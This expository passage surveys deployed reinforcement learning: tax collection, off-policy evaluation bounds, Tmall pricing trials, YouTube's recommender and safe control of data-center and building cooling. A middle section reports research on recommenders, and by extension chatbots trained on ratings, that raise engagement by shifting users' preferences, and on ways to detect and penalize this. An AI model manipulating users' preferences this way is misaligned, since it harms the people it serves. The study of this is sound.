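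Staff time was the other limit. A phone call took 0.14 hours on average, a levy 0.09 and a field visit 0.625. The call center had 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 calls if its staff did nothing else. Abe and colleagues required these limits to hold at all times, not just over the long run as in Altman's constrained MDP. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed collection actions would not much alter the overall mix of taxpayers.

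The learning procedure alternated between estimating values and allocating staff:

1. From past cases, estimate how much money each action brings in immediately. A regression program divides taxpayers into segments within which an action has a similar effect.
2. Assign actions to the segments so as to maximize the estimated total, within the legal and staff limits.
3. Estimate the value of each action again, this time as the immediate payment plus the value of the taxpayer's next state under the assignment from step 2.
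4. Return to step 2 with the new values.

In symbols, the value of action a in state s after round k is

V_k(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γV_{k−1}(s′, π_k(s′))],

where R is the immediate payment, s′ is the next state and π_k is the best policy that respects the limits. The ordinary Bellman equation would assume the best action in s′ even if nobody had time to carry it out. As a made-up example, suppose a levy collects $1,000 on average, the staff can serve 100 levies a day, and new warrants make 200 cases a day ready for a levy. The ordinary equation values a warrant at nearly $1,000. The constrained version values it at about $500, because only half the cases will get a levy.

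One segment in the deployed system shows that the calculation accounts for later steps. The system assigned warrants to 5,103 of the segment's cases and no action to 152. By definition, every case in the segment had at least one source of money that could be levied, which matters for the step after the warrant.

The system learned from about a million records of earlier cases, without exploring, and a project team of 5 to 15 people checked its rules and assignments. Once in operation, it directed over 30,000 automated actions a week and sent more than 8,000 pieces of work to staff. But the main reward was money, so the hardship a levy causes a household affected the policy mainly through rules people had written.

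### An 8 percent rise in revenue

Collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22 percent, from 2009 to 2010. How much of this was due to the system depends on what would have happened without it. The figures below follow from the department's own numbers:

| Assumed growth without the system | Basis | Rise left for the system to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The department's forecast for 2010, minus the system's expected contribution | $83 million |
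| 2% | Low end of the usual yearly rise | $63 million |
| 4% | High end of the usual yearly rise | $43 million |
| 6% | The rise in 2009, before the system | $22 million |

Miller and colleagues credited the system with $40 to $50 million in its first year. They had reasons to expect a poor 2010. A new program that matched bank accounts to debtors had raised collections in 2009, but they expected its effect to fade. The department also could not replace staff who left, and its call center was understaffed until October. However, the economy was beginning to recover. The governor was also asking the department to collect more to reduce the budget deficit, according to INFORMS (2011), the professional society that made the project a finalist for its annual prize. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of the new policy.

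Changes in warrants and levies are more informative. The department filed 9 percent fewer warrants but collected 22 percent more per warrant. It served 3 percent fewer levies and collected 11 percent more from each. In a short summary with the same title as the technical paper, Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) reported that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. Dropping the 9 percent of warrants that collected the least could raise the average by at most 10 percent, even if those warrants had collected nothing. The rest of the 22 percent increase must come from better choices among the other cases or from debtors in general paying more, and the yearly totals do not show which.

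Leaving a random sample of cases under the old procedure would have helped settle the question. The software could run two models side by side until one was statistically ahead, but Miller and colleagues report no such comparison with the old rules.

### Evaluating a policy before its release

Abe and colleagues had also estimated from old records how much the new policy would collect. They used importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded reward by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the department would have taken it. Nobody had recorded the department's probabilities, so they estimated those too. They estimated that the new policy would collect much more than the old practice, but importance weighting by itself gives no margin of error.

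In online marketing, the main question became how large the margin of error was in estimates of a policy's performance. Adobe sells software that chooses which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted to use existing logs to show, before a new policy was released, that it would probably perform at least as well as the current one.

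A made-up example shows the difficulty. Over 1,000 visits, the old policy shows ad A 900 times and gets 45 clicks, and shows ad B 100 times and gets 8 clicks. Its click rate is 5.3 percent. A new policy would show B 90 percent of the time. Each click on B now counts 0.9/0.1 = 9 times, because the new policy would show B nine times as often. Each click on A counts 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 of a time. The estimated click rate of the new policy is

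(45 × 1/9 + 8 × 9)/1,000 = (5 + 72)/1,000 = 7.7 percent.

The estimate is correct on average over many such logs, but 72 of the 77 weighted clicks came from eight people. If four of them had not clicked, the estimate would have been 4.1 percent, worse than the old policy. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. A live trial of the new policy on 1,000 visitors would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the log would have to be about nine times as long to give an equally precise estimate.

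### A guaranteed lower bound

Thomas and colleagues asked for a number that the true performance exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The simplest formula that guarantees this without assuming a bell-shaped distribution is the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality:

true average ≥ observed average − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of records, δ is the accepted probability of error and b is the largest value a single record can have. In the example b is 9, the weight of one click on B. The formula subtracts 35 percentage points from 7.7 percent and guarantees only that the click rate is above −27 percent, which is true of any click rate.

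A later inequality by Maurer and Pontil also uses the observed spread of the data and reduces the effect of b. Thomas and colleagues modified it by capping every weighted value at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped values is also a lower bound for the original ones. Their bound, with a single threshold for all records, is

true average ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n),

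where Ȳ is the average of the capped values and V is their sample variance. A high threshold makes the two deductions large, and a low one discards much of the evidence in favor of the new policy. Choosing the threshold that happens to give the best answer would invalidate the guarantee, so they used a twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to calculate the bound.

For the two advertisements, the 95 percent lower bounds are:

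| Method | Lower bound on the new policy's click rate |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −27% |
| Maurer and Pontil | −7% |
| Thomas and colleagues, threshold 1 | −0.3% |
| Student's t-test | 3.5% |

None of the bounds reaches the old policy's 5.3 percent, so 1,000 visits are not enough to justify a release. The t-test gives the highest bound because it assumes the average is normally distributed, which is doubtful when eight clicks carry nearly all the weight. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls normality a "false but reasonable assumption" and uses the word "safe" only for bounds that do not need it.

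A policy that makes a series of decisions has a harder problem, because the weights multiply:

weight of a visit = the product over t of π_new(a_t | s_t)/π_old(a_t | s_t).

If the old policy showed B 20 times in a row, the weight would be 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They simulated 100,000 runs of 20 steps and scored each run between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was about 316. The average was 0.191. Their method gave a lower bound of 0.154, compared with −129,703 from Maurer and Pontil's method and below −5 million from Chernoff–Hoeffding.

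Their marketing experiment ran in a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, and it showed no advertisements to the company's real visitors. Each simulated visitor had 31 features and received up to 20 advertisements from two groups, and visitors clicked on less than half a percent of the advertisements. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, about 12 percent more. With data from 2 million simulated visitors, the guaranteed lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.077, just above the old policy's rate. With 5 million it was 0.0803. They then added a million simulated visitors for whom the new policy chose the advertisements, which raised the bound to about 0.081, misprinted in the paper as 0.81.

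A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can realistically collect millions of records, but a hospital that wants to evaluate a policy for treating sepsis cannot. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reduced the number of records needed by resampling the data and fitting a model of the environment to each sample, but the resulting bounds are only approximately valid.

The guarantee also requires that visitors respond in future as they did in the log. A single test at the 95 percent level will approve a policy that falls short of the bound up to one time in 20, so a company that tests many bad policies can expect to approve some of them. The guarantee still holds if the log has gaps. If the old policy never showed ad B, the estimate would include no clicks for B, and because clicks cannot be negative, it would err on the low side.

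Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), presented high-confidence off-policy evaluation as a new research problem. In this line of work, a method is safe if it is unlikely to replace a policy with a worse one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) repeated this test in a procedure that proposes one improvement after another. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) used upper and lower bounds to decide automatically when to deploy a new model.

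The log must contain the actions that the new policy prefers, and collecting them costs money. Rawat describes a system for bidding on advertisements that engineers at Meta reported in 2023. To gather data, the engineers varied the bids at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the usual bid. Over two weeks, this reduced performance by about half a percent on the part of the traffic they used, and the company would not have approved going much further. The policy they learned offline then improved the company's performance measure by 0.17 and 0.16 percent in two week-long live tests, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions.

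### Pricing on Tmall

Online services usually test a new policy live with an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old or the new policy. Alibaba's shopping site Tmall could not test prices this way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) state in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that showing different customers different prices at the same time is illegal. They also had no realistic simulator, and even a slightly wrong price could quickly lose money.

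Liu and colleagues therefore kept each product's price between the lowest and highest prices of an earlier period and let it change only once a day. They trained the policy on decisions by Alibaba's pricing specialists before it set any live prices. To check it offline, they averaged the rewards from days when the recorded price was close to the one the policy would have chosen. This method is simpler than importance weighting but does not correct for the reasons behind a specialist's choice. If specialists raised prices when they expected strong demand, for example, high prices would look better than they were.

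The live trial, which began in July 2018, compared products instead of customers. The learned policy priced one group of products and managers priced another, with the groups matched by brand, category and sales pattern. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the manager-priced group from the change in the policy-priced group, so that the effect of a holiday or promotion on both groups cancels out.

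The largest difference was in a clearance sale of luxury handbags and clothes. The policy priced 500 products and managers priced 2,000. In the first 15 days all products had their normal prices, and the sale filled the next 15. The figures are averages per visitor on two separate scales, one for revenue and one for profit:

| | Revenue before sale | Revenue during sale | Profit before sale | Profit during sale |
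|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prices | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Managers' prices | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The effect on revenue is (0.22 − 0.04) − (0.16 − 0.04) = 0.06, and the effect on profit is 0.20. The managers raised revenue partly by selling below cost. The policy also sold below cost on one day, but its profits on the remaining days exceeded the loss.

In a longer trial with everyday goods, the policy priced 1,000 products and managers priced 3,000. The change in revenue per visitor from the same day a year earlier was 5.1 times as large for the products the policy priced. This ratio compares the changes in revenue per visitor, not revenue itself. For example, if revenue per visitor had risen by 2 percent under the managers, it would have risen by about 10 percent under the policy from the same starting point.

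The comparison assumes that the two groups' results move together under the same pricing policy. Liu and colleagues checked this over 30 days and found that the averages differed by 1 percent. But products of the same brand and category are close substitutes, so a cheaper handbag could draw buyers away from a similar one in the managers' group. The method would then count the lost sale as part of the policy's success.

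A related trial on Tmall's supermarket showed that experimenters can still randomize by product. In *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019), the experimenters chose 390 products with low sales and randomly assigned 40 of them to a learning algorithm. Alibaba required each price to stay within the product's price range over the previous 30 days. Revenue per customer grew more in the test group than in the control group on 26 of 30 days. Random assignment removes the risk that someone picked promising products for the test, but it does not prevent sales from shifting between groups.

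The hotel chain China Lodging Group faced the same restriction in 2015, according to Rawat. It could not charge guests different prices at the same time, and its trial had only five hotels. The experimenters compared each hotel with a weighted combination of other hotels in Shanghai, drawn from a pool of 271. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent relative to these combinations.

### Policies that change their users

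All these evaluations measure success in money or clicks and treat people's preferences as given. But the videos or articles a recommender shows people can change what they later want. In an MDP, a user's preferences are part of the state, so a policy that maximizes long-run reward may do so partly by changing them.

Suppose a user watches 40 percent of the cooking videos a service recommends and 10 percent of the angry political ones. After ten political recommendations, the user's taste changes, and the user watches 70 percent of them from then on. Over 100 recommendations, showing only cooking videos produces 40 views, while showing only political videos produces 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.7 = 64. A learner that counts only the next 15 recommendations would choose cooking videos, which get 6 views to the political videos' 4.5, but political videos get more views once it counts more than 20.

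The user did not ask for this change, and the reward does not penalize it. The political policy would score higher in a long enough A/B test, and a high-confidence lower bound could certify it as an improvement, because both measure only views. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can have the same incentive.

### YouTube's recommender

YouTube provides the best-documented case of RL in a large recommender. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that chose from millions of videos. The state summarized the user's history, and the reward came from signals such as clicks and watch time. The policy was one of several programs that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations before the user saw them.

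The recommender learned from logs because the only way to observe a reward was to recommend a video to a real user. Most of the logged choices came from other recommenders, so Chen and colleagues used importance weighting. They had to estimate how likely the other recommenders were to make each choice, as in the New York system, and they capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 percent.

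The exact weight for a logged recommendation is the product of three ratios. The first compares how often the new and old policies bring users to the state in which the recommendation was made, the second compares the probabilities of the recommended video, and the third compares the probabilities of all later recommendations. Their product varies too much to be useful, so Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the recommended video. They therefore omitted the ratio of states, which would reflect shifts in users' tastes. The reward for a recommendation still includes later viewing, but Rawat reports a reward horizon of only 4 to 10 hours, so slower changes in taste would mostly fall outside it.

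In live experiments, the correction for logged choices nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks. It raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent but did not significantly change watch time. A further correction for recommending several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 percent, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent. Rawat notes that Chen and colleagues did not establish whether any gain came from changes in users' later behavior, and they reported no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity.

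In a talk in early 2019, Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, described influencing users as an advantage. The New Statesman quoted her as saying, "We can really lead the users towards a different state," in contrast to recommending familiar content. The remark became widely known through The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), which used one man's viewing history to trace his move into far-right videos. YouTube officials denied that the algorithm steered users to more extreme content, according to a passage from the article quoted in Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019). The man had also spent time on the message board 4chan. His history shows that viewing habits can change in this way on YouTube, but it does not show how much the recommender contributed or whether the RL component played any part.

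### Simulated users

The clearest demonstrations of the incentive come from simulation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether a short horizon removes it. In their small test, one action lowers the present reward but raises the next one, so a learner trained only for immediate reward should not take it. Some learners did take it once an outer training loop repeatedly copied the more successful ones, because success over many steps then determined which learners were kept. Some learners using Q-learning, a standard RL method, took it even without such a loop.

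In a simulated news service, learners with a strong outer loop made more accurate predictions partly by changing which users visited and what interested them. Krueger and colleagues countered this by regularly moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. A company running a live service also has an outer loop if it keeps whichever recommender gets the most watch time, but it is unknown whether such selection is strong enough to produce the effect in practice.

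In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on logged interactions to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared that prediction with a set of "safe shifts", such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence, and penalized the recommender's policy for departing from them. In their simulation, recommenders trained for long-run engagement pushed users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty prevented this while keeping much of the engagement.

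The simulation contained the users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues could check the model's estimates. A live service has only clicks and viewing times, which do not directly show what a person wants. Someone also has to decide which changes in users' preferences are acceptable, because a user may be glad that recommendations led them to enjoy a new kind of music.

Later work has improved the learning method more than the evidence about users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's approach by multiplying the probability ratios over several recommendations. This avoids the bias that comes from ignoring differences in the states users reach, but the learner still trains only on logged sessions. In his 2026 survey, Rawat attributes the demonstrated gains of YouTube's system to changes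 in which videos it nominated, not to any measured change in users' preferences.

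## Cooling data centers and commercial buildings, 2016 to 2025

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and they slow down, shut off or fail if that heat isn't removed. Air-handling units on the server floor blow cold air past the racks and transfer the heat to water, which chillers and evaporative cooling towers cool and send back. A controller sets the fan speeds, valve positions, water temperature and number of chillers running. Overheating can be measured directly with a thermometer, unlike a change in a viewer's tastes. Google ran many of these cooling plants and also owned the AI company DeepMind. Data center cooling was a stated motive for two papers on safe exploration, from 2017 and 2018, with authors from these companies.

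### From advice to direct control

Google's first system recommended actions to operators, who vetted them and carried them out themselves. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the plant within its limits.

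Evans and Gao reported a 40 percent cut in cooling energy and a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. The two figures are consistent if cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead. Their graph shows one typical day of testing. PUE dropped when the engineers turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Because the equipment was the same throughout, this is good evidence of an effect, but one day is too short to establish its size over a year.

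The operators picked up some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they told Google that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do without them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that it now controlled cooling directly in several data centers. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the plant the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety limits. They listed eight safeguards:

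- The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the plant's local control system checks it again against its own limits.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations of the limits.
- If a violation occurs, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
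- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- The old rules remain available as a backup controller.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

Only the confidence estimate is part of the learning system. The other safeguards would protect a plant from any faulty controller, and keeping the old rules as a backup is the same idea as Siemens's backup policy for turbines. As in Darmstadt, the automatic switch happens only after a violation, so the limits need some margin.

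Gamble and Gao measured savings in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing heat at a rate of about 3.5 kilowatts. The system improved on past performance by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. A plant that used to need 0.60 kilowatts per ton would have needed about 0.53 at launch and 0.42 after nine months. Over those months the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attributed the improvement to the extra data. As with New York's tax revenue, this was only a before-and-after comparison. Weather, server load or equipment may also have changed, and the system had not yet run for a full year.

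The system achieved these savings within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao accepted smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A narrow range keeps the plant in conditions for which the networks have plenty of data, but the networks then learn little about conditions outside it.

### Reinforcement learning or predictive control

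Rawat does not count Gamble and Gao's system as confirmed RL because they called it AI and did not name its algorithm. He names predictive control as the alternative, which uses a model to forecast the results of several possible actions and picks the best one. RL instead learns the long-run reward of an action from experience. Google's public description is consistent with both methods, since it says only that networks predict future energy use and the system selects the actions with the lowest predicted use.

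The strongest evidence for RL comes from a later project by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's core algorithm as similar to the one that cooled Google's data centers. Its networks learn to predict how much energy the plant will use in the 15 minutes after an action, given how it is currently run. The system then chooses better actions, collects data on the results and retrains each day. This is a form of policy iteration, a standard RL method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

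If Google's controller worked in the same way, it was RL, but close to predictive control because it looked only a short time ahead. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) also classifies Google's controller as RL. This is the more likely description, but it is unconfirmed because Luo and colleagues did not publish that controller, and "similar" does not specify which parts the two systems shared. Whether it is called RL or predictive control, its safety depended on learned predictions of how an action would affect the plant.

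### Learning how a server floor responds

Good predictions require data on actions the old controller seldom took. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, asked how to collect such data safely in Google's cooling systems. They started from an action already known to be safe, which was to run the fans and the water flow very high. This wastes energy but keeps the air cold.

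They assumed that the plant follows a linear model,

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise,

where x_t is the vector of sensor readings at time t, u_t is the vector of control settings, and A and B are unknown matrices. The data give an estimate of A and B and a margin of error that contains the true values with high probability. An action counts as safe only if the readings stay below their limits for every A and B within this margin. The algorithm starts at the action known to be safe and expands a ball of settings around it for as long as every setting in the ball passes the test. The learner can then explore freely inside the ball.

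As a made-up example, suppose the air is at 24 °C, the limit is 26 °C, and each percentage-point cut in fan speed raises the temperature by 0.1 to 0.3 °C. The learner must assume 0.3, so it may slow the fans by at most 6.7 points. If more data narrow the range to 0.18–0.22, it may slow them by at most 9.1 points. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Lu and colleagues tested the method on a stylized model of data center cooling.

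Three of the paper's authors also took part in an experiment on a real server floor. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used a much simpler rule for exploring. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed and valve opening took a random step,

u_{t+1} = max(u_min, min(u_max, u_t + v)),

where v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The setting could never leave the range from u_min to u_max, which the researchers chose from historical data, and could never change by more than Δ at once, because large jumps wear out hardware. After three hours they fitted a linear model to the results. The controller then used the model to plan a sequence of settings, applied only the first and planned again 30 seconds later. Lazic and colleagues called this model-based RL as well as predictive control, so the two labels could apply to the same system at Google.

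They trained the same kind of model on two other sets of data and ran each resulting controller for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use in arbitrary units, and cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

| Data used to train the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| One week of the old controllers' records | 117.9 |
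| Three hours of always taking the action that seemed best | 140.4 |

Conditions differed between the days, but the model trained on random exploration was also the cheapest within each of four ranges of water temperature and server load. The week of records contained 56 times as much data, but the old controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model trained on those records could predict well by learning this fixed difference, without learning what the fans and valves do.

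Over a week, the new controller cut costs by about 9 percent compared with the old ones when it controlled the temperature of the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues described this as a potential saving that would need longer tests to confirm, and by their planning measure the old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low. The limits on fans and valves were strict, but temperature was only a target. The calculation penalized the squared distance from that target in either direction but did not forbid overheating. The restricted range of settings and the frequent replanning kept the floor safe.

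### The safety layer

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind and the Technion in Israel, proposed a way to enforce temperature limits directly. It named a data center cooling unit as one intended application and aimed for no violations during learning. Penalties in the reward cannot achieve this, because the learner has to break a limit many times before it learns to stop. The methods of Thomas and colleagues required knowing how the logged decisions had been made, but the people and software that run a plant rarely follow a policy that anyone can write down.

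Their method needs only records of single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A safety signal c is a quantity with an upper limit C, such as the temperature in an aisle. They assumed that its next value is approximately

c′ ≈ c + g(s)·a,

where a is the vector of control settings and g(s) is a vector of sensitivities, one for each setting. A small neural network calculates g(s) from the current state s, so the sensitivities may change with conditions. Within any one state, though, the effect of the action is a straight line.

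The policy proposes an action μ. The safety layer, a calculation placed between the policy and the plant, replaces it with the closest action that meets the limit:

minimize ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If the proposed action already meets the limit, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies on the boundary, where c + g·a = C. This boundary is flat, and the shortest route to a flat surface is at right angles to it, which here is the direction of g. The corrected action must therefore have the form a* = μ − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into the equation for the boundary gives

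c + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, so λ = (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g).

When the limit is already met, this formula gives zero or a negative number, and the safety layer sets λ to zero.

Suppose the signal is at 24 and its limit is 26. The sensitivities are (2, 1) and the policy proposes the action (1, 1).

1. The predicted signal is 24 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 27, which exceeds the limit by 1.
2. The sum of the squared sensitivities is g·g = 4 + 1 = 5, so λ = 1/5 = 0.2.
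3. The corrected action is (1 − 0.2 × 2, 1 − 0.2 × 1) = (0.6, 0.8).
4. The predicted signal is now 24 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 26, exactly at the limit.

The first setting changes twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect on the signal. Lowering only the first setting, to 0.5, would also work, but the result would be slightly farther from what the policy proposed.

With several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculated λ for each one and applied only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the right answer if at most one limit affects the solution. Suppose the same plant has a second signal, now at 10, with a limit of 10.1 and sensitivities of (−1, 1). The proposed action (1, 1) leaves it at 10, but the corrected action (0.6, 0.8) raises it to 10.2, so fixing the first violation causes another. A general optimization program would find the action (0.63, 0.73), which meets both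 limits. Dalal and colleagues avoided such programs because the formula is faster and takes three lines of code. They suggested merging signals that interact into one, and left handling more than a few signals for future work.

They tested the layer in four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to follow a target inside a box and two with a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. They chose these tasks because the equations of motion resemble those for heat transfer and for pumping water. The distance to each wall was a separate safety signal, and usually only the nearest wall mattered, so the assumption of one active limit was reasonable. In ten training runs per task, the learner with the safety layer never broke a limit. It also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only one to learn at all. Penalties for approaching the walls did not prevent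 violations at any of the six distances tried.

The result excludes any violations during the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to learn the sensitivities. In a plant, each of those violations would mean a takeover by the backup controller. The safety layer also worked less well when Dalal and colleagues kept one random action fixed throughout each of these episodes, even though the linear model's predictions became more accurate.

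The method also works only if changing the current action can prevent a violation within one or a few steps. This is plausible for a fan, which changes the airflow immediately, but a chiller that has just shut down may have to stay off for hours.

### The Trane trials

Cosmin Paduraru, who coauthored the safety layer paper, was also one of two lead authors on the paper about the trials that Luo and colleagues ran with Trane. The two sites were a university plant that cooled several buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both were harder to control than a data center because they had several chillers to coordinate and their demand for cooling changed with the number of people present, while a data center's demand is fairly steady.

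The state consisted of 50 measurements, and the action consisted of 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The software could check 59 constraints before acting because they applied to the actions themselves, such as the lowest permitted water temperature setting. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the software could only predict.

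The algorithm, BCOOLER, did not correct a proposed action as the safety layer does. Every five minutes it went through a list:

1. Generate up to 100,000 actions that satisfy all the action constraints.
2. For each action, use ten neural networks to predict the average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading. The spread among the ten networks indicates how uncertain the prediction is.
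3. Discard every action for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit.
4. In 95 percent of cases, choose the remaining action with the lowest predicted power plus one standard deviation. In the other 5 percent, explore by choosing at random, favoring actions with low predicted power minus one standard deviation.

In the following made-up example, the water must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C):

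| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted highest water temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.2 ± 0.5 |
| B | 395 ± 30 | 44.0 ± 0.6 |
| C | 380 ± 10 | 44.4 ± 0.9 |

Action C uses the least power, but the algorithm discards it because 44.4 + 0.9 is above 45. The algorithm would normally choose A, which scores 410 against 425 for B. When exploring, it would favor B, which scores 365 against 390 for A, because B might be much better than predicted. Uncertainty therefore makes an action more likely to fail the safety check, and can count in its favor only after it has passed.

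Luo and colleagues considered penalizing readings outside their limits, since the managers would accept small violations, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be. The weather and other chance events also made it impossible to guarantee that readings would stay within their limits, so the algorithm keeps them there only if its predictions are right.

The old rule-based controller ran until an operator flipped a switch to give BCOOLER control. Control returned to the old controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, but only Trane could turn it on again.

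Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days so that both would face similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, and the baseline was fair because the engineers had tuned the old controllers before the trials. The savings over a whole year are less certain, because both trials took place as the seasons were changing. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, and smaller when the equipment ran close to its maximum. They also grew over time, which might reflect learning, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

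BCOOLER achieved some of its savings by often running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which let the chillers use less power. The old controller kept the target temperature for this water fixed.

### Limits that managers could not write down

A facility manager can usually look at a situation and tell whether something is wrong, but the managers in the Trane trials had never had to list every such situation in advance as inequalities a program can check. Luo and colleagues compiled the 83 constraints in long discussions with them and with Trane. Some were complicated; one upper limit on a temperature, for example, combined six other quantities, including both measurements and values that a manager might change.

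The constraints also conflicted at times, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. For example, suppose a plant's water temperature is set to 42 °F. One rule limits changes to 1 °F per step, and another requires a setting of at least 44 °F whenever only one chiller is running. Each rule is sensible, but when the plant goes down to one chiller, no setting satisfies both. The engineers had to trace each conflict and ask the managers which rule they needed.

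The engineers found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if a constraint had not ruled it out, and Trane then agreed to relax the constraint. The old controller also broke some of the limits on readings, about as often as BCOOLER did, and Luo and colleagues concluded that in some cases the limits were too tight. The number of violations therefore depends on how well the constraints were chosen as well as on how safe the policy is.

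These checks are much better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are missing. An overly strict rule eventually leaves the program with no allowed action, or blocks something the old controller does every day. A missing rule goes unnoticed until the policy does something that nobody thought to forbid. In the Trane trials, the main protection against that was that people on both sides could turn the system off.

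Another problem was that the networks learned from the records of the old controller, which followed fixed rules and often used the same settings. They could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and many ignored the actions completely. Such a network has a low prediction error but gives every action almost the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* similarly reports that studies in the wider field rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy savings.

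Luo and colleagues dealt with this by writing tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers instead of one uses more energy when the load is around 200 tons but less at 800 tons. The test for this relationship changes the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checks whether the network's prediction moves in the right direction by roughly the right amount. The average score on a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To improve the scores, the engineers cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, even when this made the ordinary prediction error worse. They also stopped training on the old controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER.

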